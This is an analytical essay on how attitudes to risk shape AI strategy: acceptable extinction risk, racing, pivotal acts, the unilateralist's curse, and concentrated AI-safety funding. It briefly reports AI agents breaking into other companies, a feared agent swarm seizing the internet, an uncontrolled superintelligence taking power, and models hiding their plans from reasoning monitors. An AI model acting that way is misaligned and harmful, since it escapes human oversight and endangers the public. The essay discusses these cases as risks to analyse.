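This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with the chance that humanity dies in place of the chance that a person does. For research that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the two formulas give:

| Yearly danger of waiting | Launch when the risk falls to | Delay if the risk is 20% now | Delay if it is 50% now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance that a person dies (Bostrom) | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
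| 1% chance of extinction (Binder) | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction (Binder) | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% chance of extinction (Binder) | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |

The impersonal view justifies delaying AI much longer unless other dangers are severe. It also means that humanity's interests conflict with those of people who think mainly of their own survival. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction could reasonably launch AI at a risk of 8.7%, even if humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 0.9%. Binder worries that sharing safety techniques could backfire if it makes AI safe enough to tempt such a government to launch but not safe enough for everyone else.

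Caring about future people can also favour launching AI despite a high risk of extinction. If waiting meant never launching, and the background risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for about 1,000 more years on average. A launch with a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a billion safe years would have a far higher expected value. Jones reaches a similar result in a simple example where AI doubles the lifespan of every future generation. A planner who doesn't discount the future should accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, because the alternative to launching now is shorter lives forever. If a later generation could launch more safely, she should wait.

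Taken literally, the impersonal argument could also require enormous sacrifices from people alive today. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think this makes the argument unsuitable as a guide for democratic governments. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes, and Jones's later estimates are consistent with this.

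### The assumptions that matter most

When AI's benefit is money, the answer depends mainly on the curvature of the utility function. Jones's planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction with logarithmic utility, but only about 4% with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Once AI also extends lives, who counts and what happens if we don't launch matter more. If the risk is 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, someone who counts only existing people should wait eight months, while someone who also counts future people and assumes a 0.1% background danger should wait 29 years. Both should launch immediately if the only alternative is never launching. Bostrom's 97% is therefore a poor guide to whether developers should launch now, even for someone who shares his person-affecting view, unless they also think waiting would barely reduce the risk.

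## How does attitude to risk change the ranking of racing, a pivotal act and incremental work?

Jones and Bostrom treat the launch of advanced AI as a single gamble and ask how much risk is acceptable, or how long to wait. People who work on AI strategy argue more about who should build it and how to stop others from building it badly. Some want a careful developer to win the race to build it. Some have hoped for a pivotal act, a single action, probably taken with the help of advanced AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects. Others prefer incremental work on safety techniques, norms and agreements.

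### What the proponents want

Racing is simplest to describe as a national policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, outlines this policy in *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2026). The US government would take some control of domestic AI development, keep chips and algorithmic secrets from leaving the country, and try to reach superintelligence before anyone else. MIRI rejects this plan, but Bessent's argument for racing China supports a similar approach.

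Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a subtler case for having a careful company at the front in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that such a company can lead its rivals to improve. They can copy its published safety techniques, and they start to care about its good practices when job candidates turn them down because of those practices. He denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he accepts that the strategy works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he worries about, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

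The pivotal act is an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. He argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In his view, building a safe but weak AI doesn't help, because somebody else will build a stronger one, so the first group with a powerful and obedient AI must use it to stop everyone else. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power the task would need. He also thinks that any AI strong enough for the task would be too strong for weakness to keep it harmless.

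Since changing strategy in 2024, MIRI has tried to persuade policymakers and the public that the world needs a global halt, according to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). Governments would first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous projects anywhere. They would track advanced chips, restrict the publication of some algorithms and agree how to deal with violations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind that would keep existing safe uses of AI. A halt has the same aim as a pivotal act, but many governments would pursue it openly and would not need a superhuman AI to do so.

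Most incremental proposals are less ambitious. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. *Success without dignity* suggests that ordinary effort might be enough. It treats danger as likely by default but not assured, because much depends on details such as how accurately people judge an AI's behaviour during training.

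### Three strategies with made-up numbers

The figures below are hypothetical and only show how the ranking depends on attitudes to risk and on the values of the outcomes. In them, a successful pivotal act has a higher value than success at racing because it would also remove later dangers.

| Strategy | Extinction (worth 0) | Mediocre future (50) | Great future (100) | Great and secure future (130) |
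|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental work | 10% | 80% | 10% | – |
| Racing | 40% | – | 60% | – |
| Pivotal act | 50% | – | – | 50% |

The next table scores each strategy under several sets of assumptions. Scores in different rows are not always comparable, so the order within each row is what matters.

| Assumptions | Incremental work | Racing | Pivotal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50 | 60 | 65 |
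| Squares probabilities | 41 | 36 | 32.5 |
| Risk-neutral, with great futures worth only 60 and 62 | 46 | 36 | 31 |
| Risk-neutral, with misery possible after any kind of survival | 31.5 | 47.4 | 54.4 |
| Squares probabilities, with misery possible after any kind of survival | 4.3 | 11.4 | 11.9 |
| Risk-neutral, with misery possible only after the two bold strategies | 50 | 39 | 43.7 |
| Squares probabilities and cares only about the difference made | 1.1 | −11.9 | −15.2 |

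A risk-neutral person ranks the pivotal act first, racing second and incremental work last. Someone who squares probabilities, as Buchak's theory allows, ranks them in the opposite order. To compare levels of caution, we can ask how many lives saved for certain a person values as much as an even chance of saving 100. More cautious people give lower numbers. If the risk function is a power of the probability, the pivotal act comes first for people who answer more than about 37, racing for those between about 32 and 37, and incremental work for those below that.

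Even a risk-neutral person can arrive at the cautious ranking if there is a ceiling on value. If a great future is worth only 60 and a great and secure one 62, a mediocre future already has most of the possible value, so there is little to gain by risking it. The ceiling doesn't have to be that low. With these probabilities, a risk-neutral person prefers incremental work to racing whenever a great future is less than 1.6 times as good as a mediocre one.

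The rows with misery add the danger, raised in Pettigrew's *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), that humanity survives into a terrible future. Suppose that, whichever strategy is chosen, one in a hundred of the futures in which humanity survives is miserable and worth −2,000. Incremental work then produces misery most often, because it keeps humanity alive most often. The person who squares probabilities gives these miserable futures so much weight that she now prefers the pivotal act, as the risk-neutral person does.

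But the miserable future might be more likely after a bold strategy. MIRI, for example, thinks a national race could lock in authoritarian rule. If racing and the pivotal act each have a 1% chance of the miserable future, taken from their chance of a great one, and incremental work has none, then even a risk-neutral person prefers incremental work. In both cases, one percentage point determines the ranking, and the result depends on which strategies carry the risk of misery.

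To apply difference-making risk aversion, we also have to say what would happen if the person's group did nothing. Suppose the world would then have a 20% chance of extinction, a 75% chance of a mediocre future and a 5% chance of a great one. Incremental work has a 10% chance of turning extinction into a mediocre future and a 5% chance of turning a mediocre future into a great one. Otherwise it has no effect. Racing or a pivotal act would replace whatever was going to happen with a new gamble.

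Racing then has a 32% chance of making the world worse, and the pivotal act has a 40% chance. Someone who squares probabilities and cares about her own effect would rather do nothing than try either. She would also give up incremental work, which adds 7.5 units on average, for two units of certain good elsewhere, because incremental work has an 85% chance of changing nothing. If she cared about the total value of the world instead, she would value doing nothing at about 32.1 and prefer both racing and the pivotal act to it.

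### When attitude to risk drops out

All these rankings assume that incremental work has only a 10% chance of ending in extinction. If that chance were 40% or more and the odds for racing stayed the same, racing would stochastically dominate incremental work, because it would offer a 60% chance of a great future while incremental work would offer at most a 60% chance of avoiding extinction. Someone should then race no matter how cautious she was about the value of the world.

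In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would take an AI that could perform a pivotal task with "a less than fifty percent" chance of killing more than a billion people. This resembles Bankman-Fried's willingness to play Cowen's game, but Cowen's player risks an Earth that would otherwise be safe. Yudkowsky thinks that AI is almost certain to kill everyone on the present course, so even a very cautious person who agreed with him should accept the same odds.

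But people who are pessimistic about incremental work are usually pessimistic about racing too. Suppose incremental work has a 95% chance of extinction, a 4% chance of a mediocre future and a 1% chance of a great one, while racing has a 99% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a great future. Incremental work then dominates. MIRI makes this kind of objection to a national race. It argues that the winner would have no reliable way to steer its superintelligence, so the AI would end up with the power instead of the United States.

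Much of the disagreement about strategy is therefore about probabilities. Last summer, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked other companies. Amodei fears that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, but he believes developers can build AI safely if they slow down. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts the same attacks and marks the anniversary of a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. Even if Amodei and Yudkowsky had the same attitude to risk, Amodei could reject a global halt and Yudkowsky could demand one.

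### Should pessimists look for variance?

The founder of FedEx is said to have taken the company's last $5,000 to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack, which covered a $24,000 fuel bill. A sensible owner of a healthy company would never do that, but FedEx was about to fail anyway, so losing the money would have left it little worse off.

The same reasoning can apply to survival. Suppose humanity survives if the quality of its efforts reaches some threshold, and that this quality follows a bell curve. If the average is one standard deviation below the threshold, we have a 16% chance of surviving. A plan that doubles the spread without changing the average raises that to 31%. If the average is one standard deviation above the threshold, the same plan lowers our chances from 84% to 69%. Someone who wants only to maximise the chance of survival should therefore favour more variance if they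 are pessimistic and less if they are optimistic.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that a bold plan doesn't change the average. If the plan also lowers the average by one of the original standard deviations, the pessimist's chance falls back to 16%, and she has gained nothing. If it lowers the average by two, her chance falls to 7%.

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish used the card game Magic to argue for long shots. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit her losses, work out which cards could still win her the game (her "outs"), and play as if she will draw them. Ladish was answering an essay in which Yudkowsky called survival very unlikely and urged people to "die with dignity", by which he meant raising the log odds of survival. For someone choosing between two plans, that means picking the one with the better chance of survival.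 Ladish agreed with the goal but found the slogan demoralising.

Several readers objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas in real life someone playing to the outs she can think of may ruin others she hasn't noticed. Another reader observed that it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so even a few people drawn to desperate schemes could outweigh many who work on good ones. Ladish agreed this was a legitimate concern, though he thought people inclined to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out. He also said he didn't currently know of any outs, and that playing to them might mean spending most of one's time looking for them.

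If a plan works only if three independent things are true, and each has a 20% chance, the plan has less than a 1% chance of working. Someone who favours the plan may be tempted to assume each of the three in turn, on the grounds that we are doomed without it. They would then be planning for a world that almost certainly isn't ours.

One way we could survive is that things are less bad than they look. Suppose a bold act would raise our chance of survival from 2% to 10% if the situation is desperate, but lower it from 90% to 50% if it isn't. We should choose the bold act only if we are more than 83% sure that the situation is desperate. Pessimism can justify a long shot, but we need to be very confident in it when being wrong would do this much harm.

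### How rivals react

Amodei rejects the picture of AI as "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the odds depend on how people build it. The three-strategy example is open to the same objection, since it sets the chance of extinction from racing at 40% no matter how many others are racing or how hard they race.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the effect of competition in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their assumptions. Each company has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The safety level is the company's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, but precautions slow the company down, so its score is c − s. The company with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, everyone's payoff is zero.

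Suppose two companies know how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing is worth 0. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival would choose slightly less than 0.3 and win the race, since a nearly 30% chance of the prize is better than none. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead. This continues until the rival has no precautions left to drop. The leader can then keep a safety level of just 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster, even though both companies would prefer a safer race.

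If the lead were 0.5, the risk would be 50%. This is the best argument for helping a careful developer get well ahead, since a larger lead lets it take more precautions. But it supports racing only if the race widens the gap, and MIRI doubts that a government could measure its lead accurately. Sharing the prize also reduces the risk. If the loser got half as much as the winner when a race ended without a disaster, a company that was 0.2 behind would not try to overtake a leader with a safety level of 0.4 or less. The risk would fall from 80% to 60% without anyone becoming more cautious.

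The prospect of a worse disaster may not slow the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when all the players would suffer the catastrophe, they can race as if the risk did not exist, however large it is. A company that is sure a rival will otherwise launch an equally dangerous AI would lose the prize by waiting and still face the same danger, so it should go first no matter how risk-averse it is. Waiting could be worthwhile only if there were a chance that the rival would also wait or would launch something safer.

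*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether rivals' plans are so fixed. Supporters of racing see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by going fast whatever the other does. The paper argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and trades safety for speed, and that its supporters exaggerate the benefits of winning. The rivals' reaction wouldn't have to be very strong to matter, since in the illustrative example a risk-neutral person prefers incremental work to racing if that reaction raises racing's chance of extinction from 40% to above 50%.

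Incremental work also depends on what rivals do. The 10% chance of extinction assigned to it would be far too low if only one company adopted careful standards.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he imagines a company that plans to shut down every other AI project by hacking, physical sabotage or threats. It would need staff who could tolerate extreme hostility towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with these staff, who might also come to distrust each other. If they built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rival companies that learned of the plan would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would hurry to build powerful AI first.

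These effects would reduce the pivotal act's chance of success, which is 50% in the illustrative example. If it fell below about 46%, a risk-neutral person would rank the pivotal act below racing, and if it fell below about 38%, they would rank it below incremental work too.

Critch agrees that unsafe AI could cause extinction, and that somebody will probably build it if the world lets every project continue. He thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't think an AI company should be the one to do it. Before a company could carry out a pivotal act, it would probably have other surprising abilities it could demonstrate to influential outsiders, who might then support regulation.

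Some readers replied that Critch was mistaking pessimism for a fallacy, since advocates of pivotal acts know that governments could act but don't expect to persuade them. As one put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another described a trade-off between technology and political power. A group that could build a perfectly obedient superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and one with unlimited political power would need no special technology, but any realistic plan needs some of each.

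In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch answered that many institutions could share the work. His example is an "immune system" for AI, with a far more secure internet and a network of devices that disable computers running rogue systems. One country might design the devices and others might install them, so no single actor would need to change the whole world at once. He argued that this was safer and more practical than leaving everything to one laboratory, but didn't claim that humanity would manage it.

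Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be open about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's sounded gentler only because it was vague. Another commenter argued that a program able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it.

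MIRI's current proposal answers some of these questions. Governments would mainly monitor advanced chips, whose supply chain is still concentrated enough for this to be promising. The proposal would also need governments to agree, which advocates of pivotal acts used to think impossible. MIRI suggests beginning with the off switch, since people who disagree about whether to halt AI can still agree that they should be able to. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* warns against ruling out drastic action on general grounds. If AI destroys the world by default and no smooth process prevents that, we can't rely on the rule that "heroism never makes a big difference" in this exceptional case. That is a fair reply to a rule of thumb, but it doesn't address Critch's objections, which are about what this particular plan would make other people do.

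### The unilateralist's curse

A company planning a pivotal act also has to trust its own judgement that the act would help. Suppose five laboratories could each carry one out, and that it would be disastrous. All five want what is best for the world, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act would help. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. With ten laboratories, it is about 65%.

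*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) named this problem. When any member of a group can act alone, and each relies on their own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, even if everyone is altruistic and nobody is reckless, because the most optimistic member decides for all of them. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* lists leaking information about weapons, geoengineering to cool the climate, and introducing rabbits to Australia as examples. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares it with the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the bidder who values an item most wins it and often pays too much.

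Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in these situations. If the five laboratories had to follow a majority vote, the chance of the disastrous act would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. The vote helps much less if the laboratories' mistakes are correlated, for instance because they have all read the same bad argument.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the curse isn't inherent in collective action, since agents who understand their own fallibility can allow for it. Suppose a laboratory initially thinks a pivotal act is as likely to be right as wrong, and its judgement is correct 90% of the time. After deciding in favour, it should be 90% confident. But if it then learns that four equally good judges decided against the act on independent evidence, its confidence should fall to about 1 in 730. A laboratory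 that reasoned like this would hold back without needing a principle of conformity. But it would have to believe that the others were good judges, and people who plan to shut down their competitors by force seldom believe that about them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a better objection, that society already discourages people from acting alone. Dissenters risk losing friends, funding and promotion, and in some places their freedom or their lives. A general principle of conformity could therefore suppress good initiatives that are already too rare. This is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and researchers with unpopular ideas, since other people can correct their mistakes. It is a much weaker reason to let one laboratory decide whether to attempt a pivotal act, because a mistake may leave nobody to correct it.

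## Do many individual gambles add up to a safe portfolio for the AI safety movement?

Few people who work on AI safety will ever have to decide whether to attempt a pivotal act. Their own gambles are smaller, such as leaving a secure job to start a research group that will probably fail. According to the portfolio argument, if enough people take long shots, some will succeed, and the movement's total achievement will be fairly steady even though most members achieve little. Each person can therefore pick the project with the highest expected value, as a risk-neutral altruist would, without worrying much about failing.

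80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* argues that if thousands of readers took on projects with a 10% chance of success, hundreds would succeed. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made a similar case for grant-makers. It was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous "hits" could make up for many failures. One of its examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's farming research, which helped start the Green Revolution and may have saved over a billion people from starvation.

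### How much risk diversification removes

The argument depends on how closely the gambles are linked. Suppose a movement makes n equal bets, each with a variance of σ² (the average squared distance of its result from the mean). Let r be the correlation between any two bets, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. The variance of the total is the sum of n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average result:

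σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding more bets shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. The table shows the standard deviation of the average (the square root of its variance) as a percentage of a single bet's.

| Correlation between bets | 10 bets | 100 bets | 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 33% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |

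With a correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of bets would be no steadier than three or four independent ones. Negative correlation reduces variance more than independence does. Rio and Renzo's risky projects always had opposite results, so their correlation was −1 and the formula gives a variance of zero.

Even a modest correlation between projects can leave a large chance that they all fail. For example, 1,000 projects might all rely on the same assumption, which has an even chance of being true. Each project has a 20% chance of success if the assumption is true and no chance if it is false. Each then has a 10% chance overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.11, but there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 will fail.

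A risk-neutral person might not mind the shared assumption, because the expected number of successes is 100 with or without it. The blog post *Risk neutrality in EA* makes this point about correlated risk and accuses Bankman-Fried of inconsistency for funding several causes instead of only the best one. But even a risk-neutral donor should spread her money if returns in the best cause diminish.

Successes can have diminishing returns too. Suppose there are ten ways of making AI safe, each with a 10% chance of working, and we need only one. If they are independent, we have a 65% chance that at least one works. If they all rely on an assumption like the one above, we have only a 45% chance. Someone who doesn't mind risk at all should still want projects that fail for different reasons. (If we needed all ten to work, correlation would help us instead.)

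### What makes AI safety projects fail together

Projects can fail together if they depend on the same beliefs. People who expect transformative AI within three years will choose different work from people who expect it in twenty, and if nearly everyone plans for three, one forecasting error could spoil most of their plans. Shared technical assumptions can have the same effect. Research groups with different funders might all be developing monitors that read a model's written reasoning. If models learn to keep their plans out of that reasoning, all of these monitors will become less effective at once.

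Some advice to altruists strengthens these links. 80,000 Hours suggests that if one scenario offers a person far more impact than the others, she may do best to act as if it will happen and ignore the rest. That may be sensible for one reader, but if thousands of readers choose the same scenario, they no longer have a diversified portfolio. In 2016 Open Philanthropy also accepted some risk of becoming an "echo chamber", because it didn't want to exclude advice from friends who shared its staff's values. It tried to compensate by disclosing relationships and looking for the best counterarguments. Taking advice from like-minded friends may help a funder find unusual opportunities, but it also makes the funder's mistakes more likely to be related.

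Dependence on a few funders is easier to measure. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, estimates that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, over 70% of the total from the funders the bulletin lists. By a standard index of concentration, this is equivalent to having fewer than two equal-sized funders. The bulletin expects Coefficient Giving to give $1 billion in 2026, about 56% of a much larger total. These figures are rough and may count some money twice.

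In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Lewars argues that funding concentration should be judged by whether grantees could replace their main funder, and he thinks many couldn't. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. Groups that look independent may therefore choose similar projects.

### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund had committed $160 million in grants, according to *Risk neutrality in EA*, and AI was first on its list of causes. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The $160 million doesn't measure the loss, because it includes any grants paid before the collapse and leaves out what people expected Bankman-Fried to give later. Lewars calls the collapse incredibly damaging, although he thinks FTX's foundation provided only a fairly small part of the movement's funding.

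Other donors were also poorly placed to fill the gap. Trammell noted in his work on investment risk that the fortune behind Open Philanthropy shrank in the same year. The movement's reputation also suffered, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, and a bad reputation can hurt organisations that never took FTX's money.

Before the collapse, Bankman-Fried had looked like proof that the portfolio argument worked. The original version of *Be more ambitious* used him as its model. Several thousand people had changed careers on 80,000 Hours' advice, and one of them was already a billionaire who had pledged his wealth to global problems. But a movement that starts with thousands of separate bets can end up depending on the one that succeeds, so it has to spread its risk again after that success to stay diversified.

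The current version no longer mentions Bankman-Fried. It says that altruists shouldn't be entirely risk-neutral, and that gambles tied to the stock market will be correlated with other altruists' gambles. It also tells readers to first eliminate paths that might do serious harm, and then aim high.

80,000 Hours now thinks it reasonable to give up a sure $2 million in donations for a 20% chance of $20 million, but doubts that it is worth giving up a sure $2 billion for a 20% chance of $10 billion. This comparison makes scale look more important than it is, because the smaller gamble doubles the expected donation while the larger one leaves it unchanged. Even slightly diminishing returns would justify rejecting the larger gamble.

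Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates the 2016 essay, still treats maximising expected value as the goal. But it adds that failed gambles can have real downsides, and that the organisation's estimates are probably too high more often than too low. Both are reasons for even a risk-neutral funder to lower its estimate of a long shot's value.

### Fortunes tied to AI companies

Much of the money that AI safety groups now hope for depends on the share prices of AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient Giving with his wife Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that the couple moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That helps with conflicts of interest, but the stake's value still depends on Anthropic's.

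Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of the company's shares. Each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a baseline, the board may add another 2%. If it did so after the first rise, the fund would hold 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its value would more than double.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts were worth about $156 billion that day. Four days later, they were worth about $12 billion less, a drop 30 times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. The estimate leaves out the founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, which was worth $112 billion at the initial price but isn't legally binding.

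Only some of this money will go to AI safety. Anthropic's example of how it might use the fund is helping with AI's effects on jobs. But new AI fortunes could easily become the field's main source of growth. The funder bulletin forecasts $250 million in 2026 from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave the field nothing in 2025 and owns a large stake in OpenAI. If each of Anthropic's seven founders also set up a foundation, grantees would have seven more places to apply, but all seven could lose money at the same time.

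Even outside scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend on their valuations. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into Hugging Face. If AI shares crashed, groups like Redwood could lose funding even though the companies' systems were no safer.

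### Mission hedging

It can still make sense for a safety donor to hold AI shares. Mission hedging means investing in something that does well when the problem you care about gets worse, so you have more money when it is most useful.

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and a dollar of safety funding does three units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A fund with $100 million in bonds would do 200 million units of good on average. If it held AI shares instead, it might have $150 million when progress is fast and $50 million when it is slow. It would do 250 million units of good on average, although it would still have $100 million in expectation.

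The advantage of holding AI shares disappears if other donors already hold enough of them. With logarithmic returns, tripling a field's total funding cuts the good done by an extra dollar to a third. If the field has three times as much money when AI progress is fast, this exactly cancels the threefold greater need, and a small donor gains nothing by holding AI shares. If the field's funding depends even more on AI shares, she does better with investments that rise when AI companies do badly. A donor with most of her wealth in Anthropic may well be in this position if her field's other large donors also depend on AI shares.

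AI share prices are also an imperfect measure of danger, because a serious accident could make them crash just when safety work became most urgent. The money may also arrive too late. Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing to sell all their shares, and the swarm of agents that Amodei fears could appear before then.

### Losses that spread to others

In the original *Be more ambitious*, 80,000 Hours pointed out that start-up investors can normally lose only what they put in, but attempts to do good can make the world worse. Coefficient Giving's example is an advocacy campaign that sets back its own policy goal. This risk undermines the portfolio argument because one failure can reduce the value of everyone else's work.

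Suppose each project adds one unit of value but has an independent 1% chance of causing a scandal that halves everything the movement achieves. A founder who considers only her own unit goes ahead, because her project's scandal risk lowers that unit's expected value by only half a percent. But n such projects produce n × 0.995^n units on average, which is 61 for 100 projects, 73 for 200 and 67 for 300. Beyond about 200 projects, each new one reduces the expected value of the others by more than it adds.

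Extinction is worse because all the projects depend on the same civilisation. Small independent risks of extinction add up, for example when several AI companies each take one, and successes elsewhere in the portfolio couldn't make up for the loss.

Projects that reduce the risk of extinction can't diversify away the risk that remains either. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% and each of 100 projects removes 1% of the remaining risk, together they will reduce it to 7.3%. That is a large and fairly predictable reduction, but civilisation will still either survive or not, and someone who is risk-averse about the world has no other civilisation to offset the loss of this one.

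### More funders and better review

Lewars would use the new AI wealth to build several funders large enough to rival Coefficient Giving. They could correct each other's mistakes, and grantees could apply elsewhere if one funder lost its money or reputation. If each funder wrongly rejects 30% of good projects, two funders with independent judgement would both reject a good project only 9% of the time.

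He also doubts that existing funders can grow fast enough. Coefficient Giving made over $1 billion in grants last year, and Lewars is sceptical that any large grant-maker can more than double its giving in a year. He concedes that new foundations might compete for the same experienced staff, make worse grants at first and sometimes fund the same work twice. If they all hire from the same circle, their mistakes won't be independent. Lewars acknowledges a conflict of interest, because he runs an advisory business and a grant-making fund.

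Having more funders also makes it more likely that a harmful project will find a backer, which is a form of the unilateralist's curse. Lewars replies that there will probably be fewer than fifteen large funders, and that they can share their assessments. But if each of fifteen funders had an independent 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one did would be 54%. Having fewer than fifteen funders therefore gives little protection unless they also listen to each other.

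One solution is to set different rules for different kinds of risk. If failure would only waste the grant, any funder should be free to back the project. Coefficient Giving once approved a grant within three days of the proposal, and such speed is valuable when little can go wrong. If failure could damage the whole field or endanger the public, the rule could require two funders to agree. With the same error rates, both would approve only 0.25% of harmful projects, but also only 49% of good ones.

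Coefficient Giving already aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable, and 80,000 Hours tells readers to modify or drop options that might do serious harm. Both rules largely leave the judgement to people who may already like the project. A second opinion is more useful if it comes from someone who has different technical assumptions, doesn't depend on the same funder and doesn't own shares in the same AI company.
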